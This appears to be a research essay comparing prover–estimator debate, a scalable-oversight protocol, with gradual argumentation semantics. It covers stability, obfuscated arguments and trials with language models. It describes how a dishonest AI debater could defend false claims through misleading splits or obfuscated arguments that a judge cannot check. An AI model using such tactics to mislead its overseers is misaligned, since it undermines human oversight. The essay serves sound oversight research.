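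Another way to connect the two ideas is to keep strengths as they are and add probability on top. *Many-valued Argumentation, Conditionals and a Probabilistic Semantics for Gradual Argumentation* (2022) does this with Zadeh's definition of the probability of a fuzzy event. Under this definition, the probability that tomorrow will be "warm" is the average degree to which the possible temperatures count as warm. Here a strength is a degree and a probability is an average of degrees, so the two aren't interchangeable.

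### Down one path or up the whole graph

A debate runs from the top down. It checks the estimator's first report against the levels below along one path, and never computes the probability of the main claim from the leaves. With twelve subclaims per claim and three levels, the tree has 1,728 leaves. A debate covers three splits, with 36 subclaims in total, and the judge checks one leaf.

A gradual semantics can't return a result until every argument has a base score, and the same tree has 1,885 arguments, including the main claim. Potyka proves that the single upward pass takes time proportional to the size of the graph, so the arithmetic is trivial, but finding a defensible base score for every argument is hard.

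Strengths in a QBAF are always consistent from one level to the next because each is computed from the strengths below it, but an estimator's probabilities can be inconsistent. If the estimator gives the main claim a probability of 0.352 and then reports that exactly one subclaim is false, its distribution implies a probability of 0 for the main claim. The prover can then bet "too high" and collect 0.352 times the weight of that round.

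However, the consistency check can miss a false assumption of independence. Suppose exactly one of the twelve subclaims is false, nobody can tell which, and the estimator wrongly treats them as independent. It gives the main claim 0.352 and each subclaim 11/12. These numbers are consistent with each other, so the prover gains nothing on average from the consistency check. The marginal probabilities are right, so a prover that picks blindly gains nothing at the leaf either. The judge sees only one subclaim and can't tell whether subclaims fail together or separately.

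The mistake reduces the estimator's reward only through the initial payment. A prover that defends the false claim receives 35% of what a correct answer would earn against an honest estimator, and it would have received nothing if the estimator had used the information it had. Debate training therefore gives the estimator some incentive to get dependence right, though a less direct one than for the marginals. A gradual semantics provides no such incentive.

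When Han and colleagues set the top claim's starting score to a model's direct answer, that score corresponds to the estimator's first report in a debate. The semantics then combines the score with the arguments below the claim, whereas in a debate the first report stays fixed and the prover bets on its error.

### Contesting a number

In prover–estimator debate, only the prover can contest a probability. It does so by betting against the estimate, and it is penalized if the bet is wrong. The estimator can't contest the prover's choice of subclaims, and neither side can contest the combining rule or the judge's verdict.

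In a QBAF, a user can change a base score, add an argument or remove a link. Han and colleagues also describe graphs in which each link has a weight between 0 and 1 that multiplies the strength passing through it, and they cite work by Yin and colleagues on contesting results by adjusting these weights. If a user persuades everyone that the first of the twelve attackers is irrelevant and sets the weight of its link to 0, DF-QuAD raises the main claim's strength from 0.352 to 0.384.

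This openness suits questions on which people may reasonably differ. In an example from Hunter and colleagues, Jack and Jill wonder whether their train will be late. A travel app predicts that it will be on time. Jack knows the line and ignores the app because he has found it unreliable, while Jill has always found it accurate. In a QBAF with weighted links, Jack could give the app's link a weight of 0 and Jill could leave it at 1, so each would get a strength that fits their view. A debate with one judge and one combining rule gives both the same answer.

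But a user can change a weight without penalty, even when the change is unjustified. A user who wants the claim with twelve attackers to pass the threshold of 0.5 only has to lower all twelve weights to 0.67, which raises the strength to 0.502. Others can see the change and object, but the formula doesn't determine who is right. A prover that made the equivalent move would have to bet on it, and would lose on average unless it had information that the estimator lacked.

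The bet protects only against errors that a trained prover can find and a judge can confirm. In gradual argumentation, a loan applicant who knows that the bank has an outdated address can correct a base score, but the rules of prover–estimator debate don't give the applicant a way to do this.

### Writing an attack into a combining rule

A QBAF includes attack and support relations by definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that prover–estimator debate lacks the argument and counterargument structure of the original 2018 proposal.

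A code review illustrates the older style. One model writes a program, and another alleges that one of its functions returns a wrong value. The first model traces the function to show that it doesn't. The second disputes one step of the trace, a call to a software library, by challenging what the library does. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the live system runs a different version, which a person can check in a minute.

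As a QBAF, this exchange, shortened to four arguments, is a chain of attacks. Suppose the base scores are 0.9 for "the program is correct", 0.6 for the alleged bug, 0.8 for the documentation and 0.9 for the point about the version. Under DF-QuAD, adding the point about the version lowers the strength of "the program is correct" from 0.79 to 0.40.

A combining rule can also express an attack, because it can contain "not". Brewka and Woltran's abstract dialectical framework, a kind of argument graph, already allows this. *Bridging abstract dialectical argumentation and Boolean gene regulation* (2024) explains that the truth of each argument in the framework may be any Boolean function of the arguments that link to it. *Abstract Dialectical Frameworks are Boolean Networks (full version)* (2024) gives an example in which $v$ holds if $p$ holds and $t$ doesn't.

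Applied to the nine studies, such a rule could be

$$M_D(z)=\text{Majority}(z_1,\dots,z_9)\ \text{AND NOT}\ z_{10},$$

where $z_{10}$ is the claim that the manufacturer withheld unfavourable trials. Under the definition in *On the Relative Expressiveness of Argumentation Frameworks, Normal Logic Programs* (2014), a link is an attack if accepting its source never turns the target from false to true. Here $z_{10}$ is an attack and the nine studies are supports. The debate can move to $z_{10}$ like any other subclaim, and the prover can split it again, with further attacks inside. With six good studies, the extra condition raises $\rho$ from 3 to 4.

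Combining rules can express links that are neither attack nor support, whereas every link in a QBAF must be one or the other. For example, the claim that two instruments agree could have two subclaims, that the first instrument reads high and that the second reads high. A high reading on the first supports the claim if the second is also high and counts against it if the second is low.

Prover–estimator debate gives the opponent no way to raise the objection. The prover writes the subclaims, and it has little reason to include $z_{10}$ unless someone forces it to. Suppose it lists only the nine studies and the agreed rule is a plain majority. The estimator knows about the withheld trials and gives "the drug works" a probability of 0.2. It also truthfully reports that six of the nine studies are good. The majority rule then implies a probability of 1, the prover bets "too low", and the estimator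 loses 0.8 times the weight of the round even though it was right.

The soundness proof assumes that such misleading splits don't occur, but in practice someone has to prevent them. The rules could require every split to include one more subclaim, stating that no further fact overturns the conclusion. The estimator could then express its doubt through the probability it gives that subclaim. But an honest prover would have to defend a claim about everything it had left out, which no judge can check by looking at one leaf.

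## What each approach assumes about stability

In prover–estimator debate, an honest prover can be sure of its reward only if it has a stable argument. A gradual semantics needs no stability assumption when the arguments form a tree, because it returns a strength for every argument, however fragile the reasoning. It needs one only when arguments attack or support each other in a cycle.

### Trees and cycles

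Potyka's proof that strengths always exist on graphs without cycles relies on two properties of the formula. An argument with no attackers or supporters keeps its base score, and any other argument's strength depends only on its base score and the strengths of its attackers and supporters. One pass from the leaves therefore gives every argument its final strength. The older QuAD rule also always returns a number, even though its result jumps when a claim gets its first attacker.

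In a cycle, each strength depends on others that the program hasn't computed yet. The program therefore starts from the base scores and repeatedly recomputes every strength from the current ones, but the strengths may never settle. In an example that Potyka takes from a family of graphs by Mossakowski and Neuhaus, argument A has a base score of 0.9 and argument B has 0.1. Each attacks itself and supports the other. Under DF-QuAD, A's strength goes from 0.9 to 0.18, then to 0.964, 0.065 and 0.987, and ends up alternating between almost 0 and almost 1, with B's strength high when A's is low.

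This happens because each round can magnify an error. A's pooled number is B's strength minus A's. If A's strength is slightly too high and B's is too low by the same amount, the pooled number is off by twice that amount. The influence function then multiplies this by up to 0.9, so the error can grow by a factor of 1.8 per round.

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its inputs. Write $\lambda_i^{\text{agg}}$ for the constant of the aggregation function at argument $i$ and $\lambda_i^{\text{inf}}$ for that of the influence function. The strengths are certain to settle if

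$$\lambda=\max_i\;\lambda_i^{\text{agg}}\cdot\lambda_i^{\text{inf}}<1.$$

The update is then a contraction, meaning it brings any two sets of strengths closer together. It leaves exactly one set of strengths unchanged, and the program approaches that set from any starting point. After $k$ rounds, every strength is within $\lambda^k$ of its final value.

Mossakowski and Neuhaus proved the first results of this kind in 2018, for rules that add up strengths and for rules that count only the strongest attacker and supporter. Potyka restated their conditions in terms of Lipschitz constants, which extended the guarantee to DF-QuAD. For sums and products, the aggregation constant is the number of attackers and supporters. DF-QuAD's influence constant is $\max(\tau,1-\tau)$. If every base score is 0.5, the condition allows each argument only one attacker or supporter. Graphs that fail the condition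 may still settle, but they aren't guaranteed to.

The example with A and B settles if the influence function moves every base score less. Potyka divides its effect by a number $\kappa$, which he calls conservativeness. With $\kappa = 1.9$, the factor falls from 1.8 to 0.947, and A settles at about 0.705. But no claim can now move more than 53% of the way from its base score to 0 or 1. A full-strength attacker lowers a claim from 0.9 to only 0.43, instead of to 0 as under plain DF-QuAD. Potyka calls a rule open-minded if enough evidence can bring a claim arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, and observes that all the convergence guarantees known in 2018 came with a loss of open-mindedness.

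He also found that the program can keep the formula if it moves each strength only halfway to its recomputed value in each round. A then settles at 0.643 and B at 0.357, the values that plain DF-QuAD leaves unchanged. At the time, nobody had proved that small enough steps always work or found a graph on which they fail.

### Twelve small doubts

A strength that exists can still be very sensitive to the numbers below it. Suppose a claim has $n$ attackers and supporters, and each of their strengths is off by at most $\varepsilon$. In DF-QuAD, each of them shifts the pooled number by at most $\varepsilon$, because the factors that multiply the shift are never above 1. The pooled number is then off by at most $n\varepsilon$, and the claim's strength changes by

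$$|\Delta\sigma|\;\le\; n\,\max(\tau,1-\tau)\,\varepsilon.$$

In quadratic energy, the energy is also off by at most $n\varepsilon$. Potyka uses 2 as an upper limit for the slope of $h$, but the slope is $2x/(1+x^2)^2$, which never exceeds $3\sqrt3/8$, or about 0.65. So

$$|\Delta\sigma|\;\le\; 0.65\,n\,\max(\tau,1-\tau)\,\varepsilon.$$

Both limits grow in proportion to the number of children.

Take a claim that needs twelve subclaims, and suppose somebody doubts each of them by 0.01. The probability that all twelve are true may be as low as $1-12\times0.01=0.88$, if no two of them ever fail together. In a QBAF, the claim has a base score of 1 and twelve attackers with a strength of 0.01. DF-QuAD gives $0.99^{12}$, or 0.886, which is the probability if the subclaims are independent. For quadratic energy, the formulas as Alfano and colleagues write them give an energy of −0.12 and a strength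 of

$$1-\frac{0.12^2}{1+0.12^2}\approx 0.986.$$

Quadratic energy looks much steadier here, but only because it squares the total doubt. As the doubts grow, the advantage disappears.

| Doubt about each subclaim | Lowest possible probability | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.886 | 0.986 |
| 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.785 | 0.946 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.540 | 0.735 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.282 | 0.410 |

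If each doubt rises from 0.05 to 0.06, the claim's strength drops by 0.077 under quadratic energy and by 0.064 under DF-QuAD, so quadratic energy is more sensitive in that range.

The discount also depends on how the subclaims are grouped in the graph, even with no new information about them. Suppose the twelve subclaims form three groups of four. For each group, the graph contains the argument "something in this group is false", with a base score of 0 and four supporters at 0.01. These three arguments attack the main claim. DF-QuAD still gives the main claim a strength of 0.886. Under quadratic energy, each of the three arguments has a strength of only 0.0016, and the main claim rises to 0.99998, which removes almost all the doubt.

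Ignoring small doubts is harmless if they are noise, such as a rater's reluctance ever to give a perfect score, but it is a serious error if someone believes that each of twelve necessary steps has a 1% chance of being wrong.

### Four conditions compared

The debate papers contain three conditions on how errors may grow, counting the 2023 protocol's K-Lipschitz condition on plans. The table compares these conditions with contraction.

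| Condition | What changes | Factor allowed | What must satisfy it | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-Lipschitz | The probability of each rater answer | Any $K$, but the number of samples per check grows with $K^2$ | The plan that the debaters carry out | Errors too small to catch can add up to a wrong result |
| 2025 stability | The conditional probability of each subclaim | Below 1 | The honest prover's splits | The honest prover's guaranteed reward |
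| ρ-stability | The marginal probability of each subclaim | Any $\rho$ agreed in advance, but the guaranteed reward is $1/\rho^{d+1}$ | The honest prover's splits | The honest prover's guaranteed reward |
| Contraction | The strengths of all arguments, in every round of updates | Below 1 | The formula, given the base scores and the number of links | The guarantee that strengths settle on a graph with cycles |

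Contraction and the 2025 condition both require errors to shrink. As a result, the 2025 condition rules out any step that needs two subclaims to be true, and contraction limits how much the evidence can affect the top claim. If each level of a ten-level tree multiplies changes by at most 0.9, then changing every leaf by 0.5 changes the top claim by at most about 0.17.

### Finding a stable argument or choosing a stable formula

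In debate, stability is a property of the argument, and the honest prover has to find an argument that has it. Suppose exactly five of nine studies support a drug, so that $\rho$ is 5, and the protocol allows at most 4. The prover can't change what counts as a majority, so it has to look for more evidence. If it finds two more good studies that support the drug, the count becomes seven of eleven. Overturning the majority then takes two failures instead of one, and $\rho$ falls to 3.5.

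In gradual argumentation, stability depends on the update formula. Whether an update is a contraction also depends on the base scores and the number of links, but not on the content of the arguments. Someone who finds the result too sensitive can keep the same evidence and choose a less sensitive formula.

For the claim with twelve necessary subclaims, dividing the influence in DF-QuAD by $\kappa = 12$ lowers the error factor from 12 to 1. Twelve doubts of 0.01 then reduce the claim's strength only to 0.991, which no longer reflects how fragile the reasoning still is. If one of the subclaims is certainly false, the claim can't be true, but its strength is still 0.917.

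A user can test a graph by changing the base scores and recomputing the strengths. This shows how sensitive the formula is near those scores, but not how sensitive the conclusion ought to be, since quadratic energy would pass such a test at doubts of 0.01 and fail it at doubts of 0.05 for the same twelve steps.

Debate's guarantee for honest provers doesn't help with a true claim if nobody can find a stable argument for it, so its usefulness depends heavily on how many claims have one.

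### Stability from independent evidence

Brown-Cohen and colleagues argued in 2025 that stability is a natural requirement. Scientists who combine many studies usually repeat the analysis with each study left out in turn, to see whether the conclusion depends on any one of them. Similarly, a programmer can defend a large code change with many tests. A reviewer may doubt that any single test proves much but still conclude from all of them that the code probably works.

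The 2025 paper contained a theorem that turns this idea into a construction. The theorem starts from an argument that may be very fragile, such as a long list of steps that must all be correct, and assumes that people judge each step with some error. The argument is $s$-supported if, for each judgement, there are $s$ other questions that bear on the same point. The answer to each of these questions must be right with high probability, and the evidence is independent because this must hold whatever the answers to all the others are.

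The construction adapts a method that John von Neumann published in 1956 for building reliable machines from unreliable parts.

1. For every judgement at the bottom of the tree, collect several independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote.
2. Combine the results with the original rule, for example AND.
3. Make several copies of each claim at this level, each resting on fresh evidence, and take a majority vote among the copies.
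4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the top.

The votes at the upper levels are necessary because the estimator can misstate probabilities at any level, so every split has to be stable.

Suppose a claim depends on twelve subclaims all being true, and the estimator's conditional probability for each may be off by up to 0.01. Without voting, the claim can fail with a probability of up to 0.114, more than eleven times the error in each subclaim. The theorem allows only 0.005, half that error. Now suppose a majority vote over three independent pieces of evidence decides each subclaim. A vote goes wrong only if at least two pieces fail, which has a probability of at most about 0.0003. Across twelve votes, the claim fails with a probability of at most 0.0036, which is within the limit.

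Voting requires much more evidence. With three votes at each of three levels, every original judgement needs $3^3 = 27$ independent pieces. A tree with three levels and twelve subclaims per claim has 1,728 leaves, so it would need 46,656 pieces. The debate follows only one path, and the judge still checks only one leaf, but all the evidence has to exist, and an honest prover has to know which answer each piece supports.

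Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that weaker evidence, with each piece right only two thirds of the time, would also be enough if the majority vote included more pieces. The majority needs more than forty such pieces to be right 99% of the time.

The corrected version of July 2026 leaves the theorem out. Under that version's definition of stability, the construction wouldn't help, because the estimator may give any joint distribution with nearly correct marginals, including one in which two pieces of evidence for the same subclaim always fail together. For twelve necessary subclaims, $\rho$ is 12. If three pieces of evidence vote on each, the smallest sensitive blocks are pairs of pieces for the same subclaim. Each piece is in two such pairs, so a weight of 1/2 on each pair brings every piece to its limit of 1. With three pairs for each of the twelve subclaims, the votes raise $\rho$ from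 12 to 18.

Extra evidence does lower $\rho$ when it changes what the conclusion depends on. If all nine studies have to be good, $\rho$ is 9, but if a majority is enough and all nine are good, $\rho$ is 1.8. An honest prover therefore gains more from an argument with no indispensable step than from adding support to each step of a chain.

### Knowing that evidence is independent

Soundness doesn't need stability, but voting still creates a problem for safety. The construction replaces the original question with one about what most of the evidence indicates, and the two have the same answer only if the evidence is independent. If three laboratory reports each have an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. If the 1% is instead the chance that a sample shared by all three was contaminated, the majority is wrong 1% of the time, as often as a single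 report. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that their protocol doesn't check independence, so someone has to establish it by other means.

Three reports that agree may be three separate confirmations or one result copied twice. Their contents can be identical in both cases, so the judge has to know where the reports came from, rather than just ask people more questions about them. Similarly, a hundred software tests may all miss the same kind of bug if one model wrote them all and didn't account for it.

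The debaters could also argue about independence in a further debate. That debate would need its own stable arguments, and people may be unreliable at judging independence. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence for a claim can accurately say whether their truth values are independent, and they leave the question open.

Dropping one study at a time doesn't show whether the studies share a source of error. If six of nine studies support a drug, the conclusion survives the removal of any one of them, even if all six supporting results came from the same faulty instrument.

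### Proofs and other chains

Under the corrected definition, Barnes's objection about proofs concerns only the size of the reward, which can be tiny. If the prover splits a proof of 1,024 steps in half ten times, the reward is 1/2,048, so the protocol is hardly better than guessing. If the proof contained a single error, an opponent who checked one step at random would find it with probability 1/1,024.

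An argument's length matters as well as its fragility. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes described the real requirement as a combination of stability and compactness. The two trade off, and should be judged by how quickly the debate produces evidence about which debater is dishonest. A proof with ten necessary steps that the judge can check directly has $\rho = 10$ and one level, which gives an honest prover a guaranteed reward of 1/100. An argument with six good studies out of nine at each of four levels has $\rho = 3$ but guarantees only 1/243, so the short, fragile argument gives the stronger signal. Irving accepted Barnes's point in the same thread and listed compactness among the protocol's requirements.

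In the July 2026 version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest formal proofs in Lean for mathematical subclaims. A proof checker checks every step, however long the proof is, so the debate doesn't have to split the proof. A thousand steps become one leaf, "the checker accepts this file", which removes the conjunction that made the argument fragile.

Somebody still has to judge whether the formal statement means the same as the original claim. Suppose the claim is that a program sorts lists correctly, and the prover formalises it as "the output is always in increasing order". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this statement, so the judge would need to notice that the statement doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input. But a short statement is much easier to check than a long proof, and for mathematics this seems to me a good answer to the objection.

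Formal proof doesn't help with chains of ordinary judgements. For example, nobody can formally prove that the patients who dropped out of a trial didn't change its result.

A reader of the post gave an example of an unstable argument that doesn't involve a chain. The question is whether the largest human is a man, and the only evidence is an estimate of how often a randomly chosen man is larger than a randomly chosen woman. When this estimate is near 50%, a small change in it has a large effect on the answer, because the largest of several billion people comes from the far end of the distribution, where a slight difference between the groups matters much more.

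The size of the effect depends on the distribution. If sizes follow bell curves with equal spread, and there are four billion men and four billion women, an estimate of 51% makes the largest human a man with a probability of about 56%. An estimate of 55% raises this to about 76%, and 60% to about 91%. Near the middle, the probability of the conclusion changes almost six times as much as the estimate. This factor is slightly larger than the factor of 5 for a majority that depends on five studies out of nine. Because the estimate describes a share of a population, the factor is closer to the $K$ of the 2023 protocol than to $\rho$.

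The example shows only that one argument for the claim is unstable. The claim may still have a stable argument. For example, a prover could cite measurements of the largest people on record without mentioning the average man or woman.

### Are stable arguments common?

Barnes praised the technical work on prover–estimator debate but called the paper's title "a bit misleading" because the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the 2020 post. In those examples, an honest debater has a correct but delicate argument that looks like an obfuscated one. Under the corrected rules, the honest debater earns more than the dishonest one, but when every part of the argument is necessary, the difference is about as small as in the proof of 1,024 steps.

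Barnes saw some hope that the problem rarely comes up in practice, possibly because obfuscated arguments are hard to build. For any false claim, the 2020 recipe for building them needs a statement at every step that neither debater can settle. Barnes now finds it plausible that the recipe fails under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised.

Another reason would be that whatever the debaters know usually has a compact and stable argument. Barnes thinks counterexamples are easy to find, and mentions one from Christiano: a model that learns to translate without seeing translated sentences. Such a model might be right about what a phrase means because of faint patterns across millions of sentences. People who don't speak the language couldn't settle the question by checking any of these patterns. But such cases may be rare.

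The physics debates at OpenAI don't settle the question, because the honest debaters may have used the wrong tactics. Barnes suggests that they could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. In the problem about the melting ice cube, for instance, a debater could calculate how much water the ice displaces and also describe what happens when someone melts an ice cube in a full glass, which would still be evidence if the calculation contained a mistake.

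Brown-Cohen and Irving present independent evidence as one route to stability, but say their post doesn't resolve whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment.

Pfau proposed a way to test how common stable arguments are, at least for one kind of question. The debaters argue about whether a textbook uses a certain theorem to prove another, and only they can see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is correct, so checking the steps doesn't help the judge. The honest debater has to argue from what mathematicians find natural or clear, and Pfau is unsure what independent evidence would look like in that case. If honest debaters still won such debates reliably, stable arguments would probably be more common than the theory can show.

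Nobody had run that test when Pfau proposed it in 2025. Irving said that experiments since the original debate paper had been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments, and that his team hoped to build datasets designed to provoke them. Barnes would prefer fewer debates with well-trained judges who engage deeply over many shallow ones. The goal would be to see whether these debates reach the right answer with very high reliability, rather than whether they beat a baseline by a significant margin.

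## Results with language models

In June 2026, Guan and Hou published what they describe as the first complete trial of prover–estimator debate with trained language models, and their models learned almost nothing. Research on gradual argumentation has produced more working systems, in which a language model writes the arguments and their base scores, and a formula computes the verdict. These systems are about as accurate as asking the model directly, and sometimes much less so.

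### Training a prover and an estimator

Guan and Hou used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate started from the claim that a particular answer is correct. Two stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged the leaves.

Both debaters began as copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and later runs used models with 3 and 8 billion. Training lasted up to 100 iterations for the smallest model. The estimator trained in every iteration to lower its Brier score, which is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always assigns 50% scores 0.25. The prover received a reinforcement learning update every fifth iteration.

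The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 with no upward trend. Its Brier score kept fluctuating, but did not reach some of the highest peaks seen in a run without any training. The prover's average reward was mostly negative for the smallest model and near zero for the two larger ones.

The models performed poorly in a sample debate from the trained 3-billion-parameter model. The first subclaim didn't represent the main claim, and the leaf had no direct connection to the subclaim above it. The estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level, even though it could access the passage.

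### Why the models didn't learn

Guan and Hou conclude that models can't learn from the protocol's incentives through gradient-based training. They call the failures structural, not a result of the experiment's scale. But they also list small models, shallow trees and restricted decompositions as limitations, and think all three probably contributed to the failures.

The measurements don't support the abstract's further claim that the agents settled into strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses. The trained prover's outputs barely differed from the original model's, so it can't have learned to exploit those weaknesses. Guan and Hou themselves write that a frozen prover would probably have done about as well.

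The prover also had little opportunity to learn, because it was updated only once every five iterations. It therefore received only 20 updates in 100 iterations, and 24 in the 8-billion-parameter run, which took four days and 120 iterations.

Small improvements in the estimator would have been hard to see. A forecaster that picks the right side 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.24, only 0.01 better than always saying 50%. Over ten independent claims, chance alone moves the average score by about 0.03. Better calibration could not make a visible difference until the estimator had more information about the passages.

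The rewards also differed from the protocol's. Guan and Hou's estimator minimized its Brier score on separate subclaims, whereas the estimator in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol plays a zero-sum game with rewards based on consistency. The Brier score rewards accurate marginal probabilities but gives the estimator no reason to learn how the subclaims depend on each other. Guan and Hou describe the prover's reward only in general terms, as encouraging it to expose bad estimates and reach correct answers.

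Another problem is that, as they describe it, the judge's verdict on the leaf also determines the labels of the claims above it on the path. But a true leaf doesn't make the claim above it true. In the earlier example of a false claim with eleven true subclaims and one false one, this method would label the main claim true eleven times out of twelve. In the protocol, the verdict on a leaf settles only the bet on that leaf.

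Guan and Hou describe two baselines, a model that answers directly and a debate in which a challenger picks the subclaim, but report results for neither. They also say they computed accuracy on held-out questions but don't give the figures. Their only comparison is with the untrained models, which can't show whether the estimator's probabilities helped or hurt.

The experiment also didn't test obfuscation, since it had no planted errors and didn't measure whether the prover hid any. I therefore read it as evidence that small models can't yet play this game after a short training run, which is a much weaker finding than that the incentives can't be learned.

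Models can learn from simpler debates, as in the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, but even that training needed careful balancing. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of the value for single-player training. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but also stopped the critic from explaining some objections fully. Prover–estimator debate is more complicated, so it will probably need at least as much care.

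### A formula that decides debates

Han and colleagues tested gradual semantics on a different kind of task, predicting how debates between people ended. Their six datasets contain 2,186 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an online reply changed someone's mind, which side won over more of an audience, and whether the petitioner won a US Supreme Court case.

The Qnt-Arg system assigns an agent to each speaker. Each agent writes an argument for or against the predicted outcome from that speaker's perspective. In the two-level version, each agent also writes one argument supporting a first-level argument and one attacking a first-level argument. DeepSeek-V4-Flash writes and rates the arguments, a separate decision model supplies the starting score for the outcome, and DF-QuAD computes the result.

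| Method | Accuracy over all six datasets |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek, asked directly | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek, reasoning step by step | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek, majority of five answers | 76.4% |
| Decision model, asked directly | 77.0% |
| Qnt-Arg, neutral starting score | 74.8% |
| Qnt-Arg, starting score from the decision model | 78.4% |

The full system answers 31 more of the 2,186 questions correctly than the decision model does. With a neutral starting score of 0.5, the full system does about as well as DeepSeek does without any arguments.

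The arguments help most when the decision model is unsure. When its confidence was at least 80%, adding the arguments corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. The reported percentages imply that this group contained about 1,270 questions, and that the arguments produced a net gain of about 39 correct answers on the remaining 916, or roughly four percentage points.

In one example, the question was whether the side in favour of allowing performance-enhancing drugs in sport would win over more of the audience. The decision model gave this claim a probability of 0.385. The arguments raised the claim's strength to 0.526, which made the prediction correct. Without two rebuttals to emotional anecdotes, the strength would have been 0.492 and the prediction wrong. A small change in the ratings could therefore have reversed the verdict.

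The formula seems to improve accuracy beyond what the arguments alone provide. When Han and colleagues gave a language model the same two-level graph, ratings and starting score and asked it for a verdict, its accuracy was 75.1%, compared with 78.4% for DF-QuAD. This is good evidence for using a fixed rule to combine the numbers on these tasks.

But these tasks measure how well a formula predicts what people decided. If an audience favours the side with worse evidence, the correct prediction is that this side wins. Success on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that a formula can tell true claims from false ones.

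Fact-checking comes closer to that, and the results there were worse. Han and colleagues tested ArgRAG, a system that builds a QBAF from retrieved documents and scores it with quadratic energy. ArgRAG was less accurate than DeepSeek given the documents directly, by 3 to 16 percentage points in all six comparisons. Qnt-Arg did better than DeepSeek on one fact-checking dataset and worse on the other two.

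### Where the accuracy comes from

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simpler system called ArgLLM. Given a claim, a language model writes one argument for it and one against, then rates both. In the two-level version, it also writes one argument for and one against each of these, so the graph has seven arguments including the claim. DF-QuAD computes the claim's strength, and the system answers "true" if the strength is above 0.5.

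The experiments used three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical board exams. The table shows the accuracies for GPT-4o mini.

| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct true-or-false answer | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Stated confidence above 50% | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
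| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| ArgLLM, neutral start, one level | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| ArgLLM, neutral start, two levels | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| ArgLLM, starts from stated confidence, one level | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| ArgLLM, starts from stated confidence, two levels | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

When ArgLLM starts from the model's stated confidence, its accuracy is within two percentage points of using that confidence alone. When it starts from 0.5, the verdict depends entirely on the arguments, and accuracy on the reasoning and medical claims falls well below that of a direct answer. GPT-4o shows the same pattern on MedClaim, where its accuracy is 0.85 with a direct answer, 0.83 with ArgLLM starting from the model's confidence, and 0.74 with ArgLLM starting from 0.5. Both ArgLLM results use one level of arguments.

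So most of the accuracy comes from the model's initial judgment of the claim. Freedman and colleagues value the system mainly because a user can see and change the numbers that produce the verdict. In one example, the system wrongly rejected a claim until the user lowered the score of a fallacious attacking argument from 0.9 to 0.5. This is an advantage over a written explanation that may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

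These experiments barely test the differences between gradual semantics. With a neutral start and one argument on each side, DF-QuAD and quadratic energy agree on the verdict because both accept the claim exactly when the supporter has the higher score. They start to differ when many arguments combine, as with six studies for a drug and three against. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) also limits its trees to one or two levels.

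### Are the strengths good probabilities?

Neither Freedman and colleagues nor Han and colleagues report a measure of calibration in their main results. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) reports the Brier score of ArgLLM's final strength, which partly reflects calibration.

Zhou and colleagues mainly studied how to obtain the base scores. The simplest way is to ask the model how confident it is in an argument. Three alternatives generate ten samples and measure how much the samples agree in meaning. The researchers tested these four methods with three small models, the three datasets above and four versions of ArgLLM. Asking directly gave the best accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations, and was never significantly worse than the best method.

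The comparison puts the alternatives at a disadvantage. Their raw scores don't run from 0 to 1, so Zhou and colleagues ranked the scores, divided them into 20 equal groups and spaced the groups evenly over that range. Many arguments therefore get low scores even if the model is confident in nearly all of them. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this step probably hurts the alternatives. They also ran each experiment only once.

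Accuracy can improve while the Brier score gets worse. With Llama 3.1 on StrategyClaim, replacing the neutral starting score with the model's own confidence raised one-level accuracy from 0.594 to 0.600 but worsened the Brier score from 0.239 to 0.324. As probabilities, the strengths were therefore worse than answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25. Across all the experiments with directly stated confidence, 11 of the 36 combinations had Brier scores worse than 0.25. None of the 11 involved GPT-4o mini, the most accurate of the three models, whose Brier scores ranged from 0.135 to 0.225.

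A Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell true claims from false ones, so it can't show by itself whether claims with a strength of 0.8 are true 80% of the time. Zhou and colleagues also don't report the Brier score of the model's confidence without any arguments, so we can't tell whether the formula made that confidence better or worse.

Nobody checked the base scores against the truth either. This is difficult with ArgLLM because the model is prompted for a single number that covers both whether an argument is true and how strongly it bears on the claim. Han and colleagues ask for these separately, which raised Qnt-Arg's accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. Alfano and colleagues report that their adjusted ratings have a more meaningful spread, but that doesn't make the ratings accurate.

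### Can the judge get the last step right?

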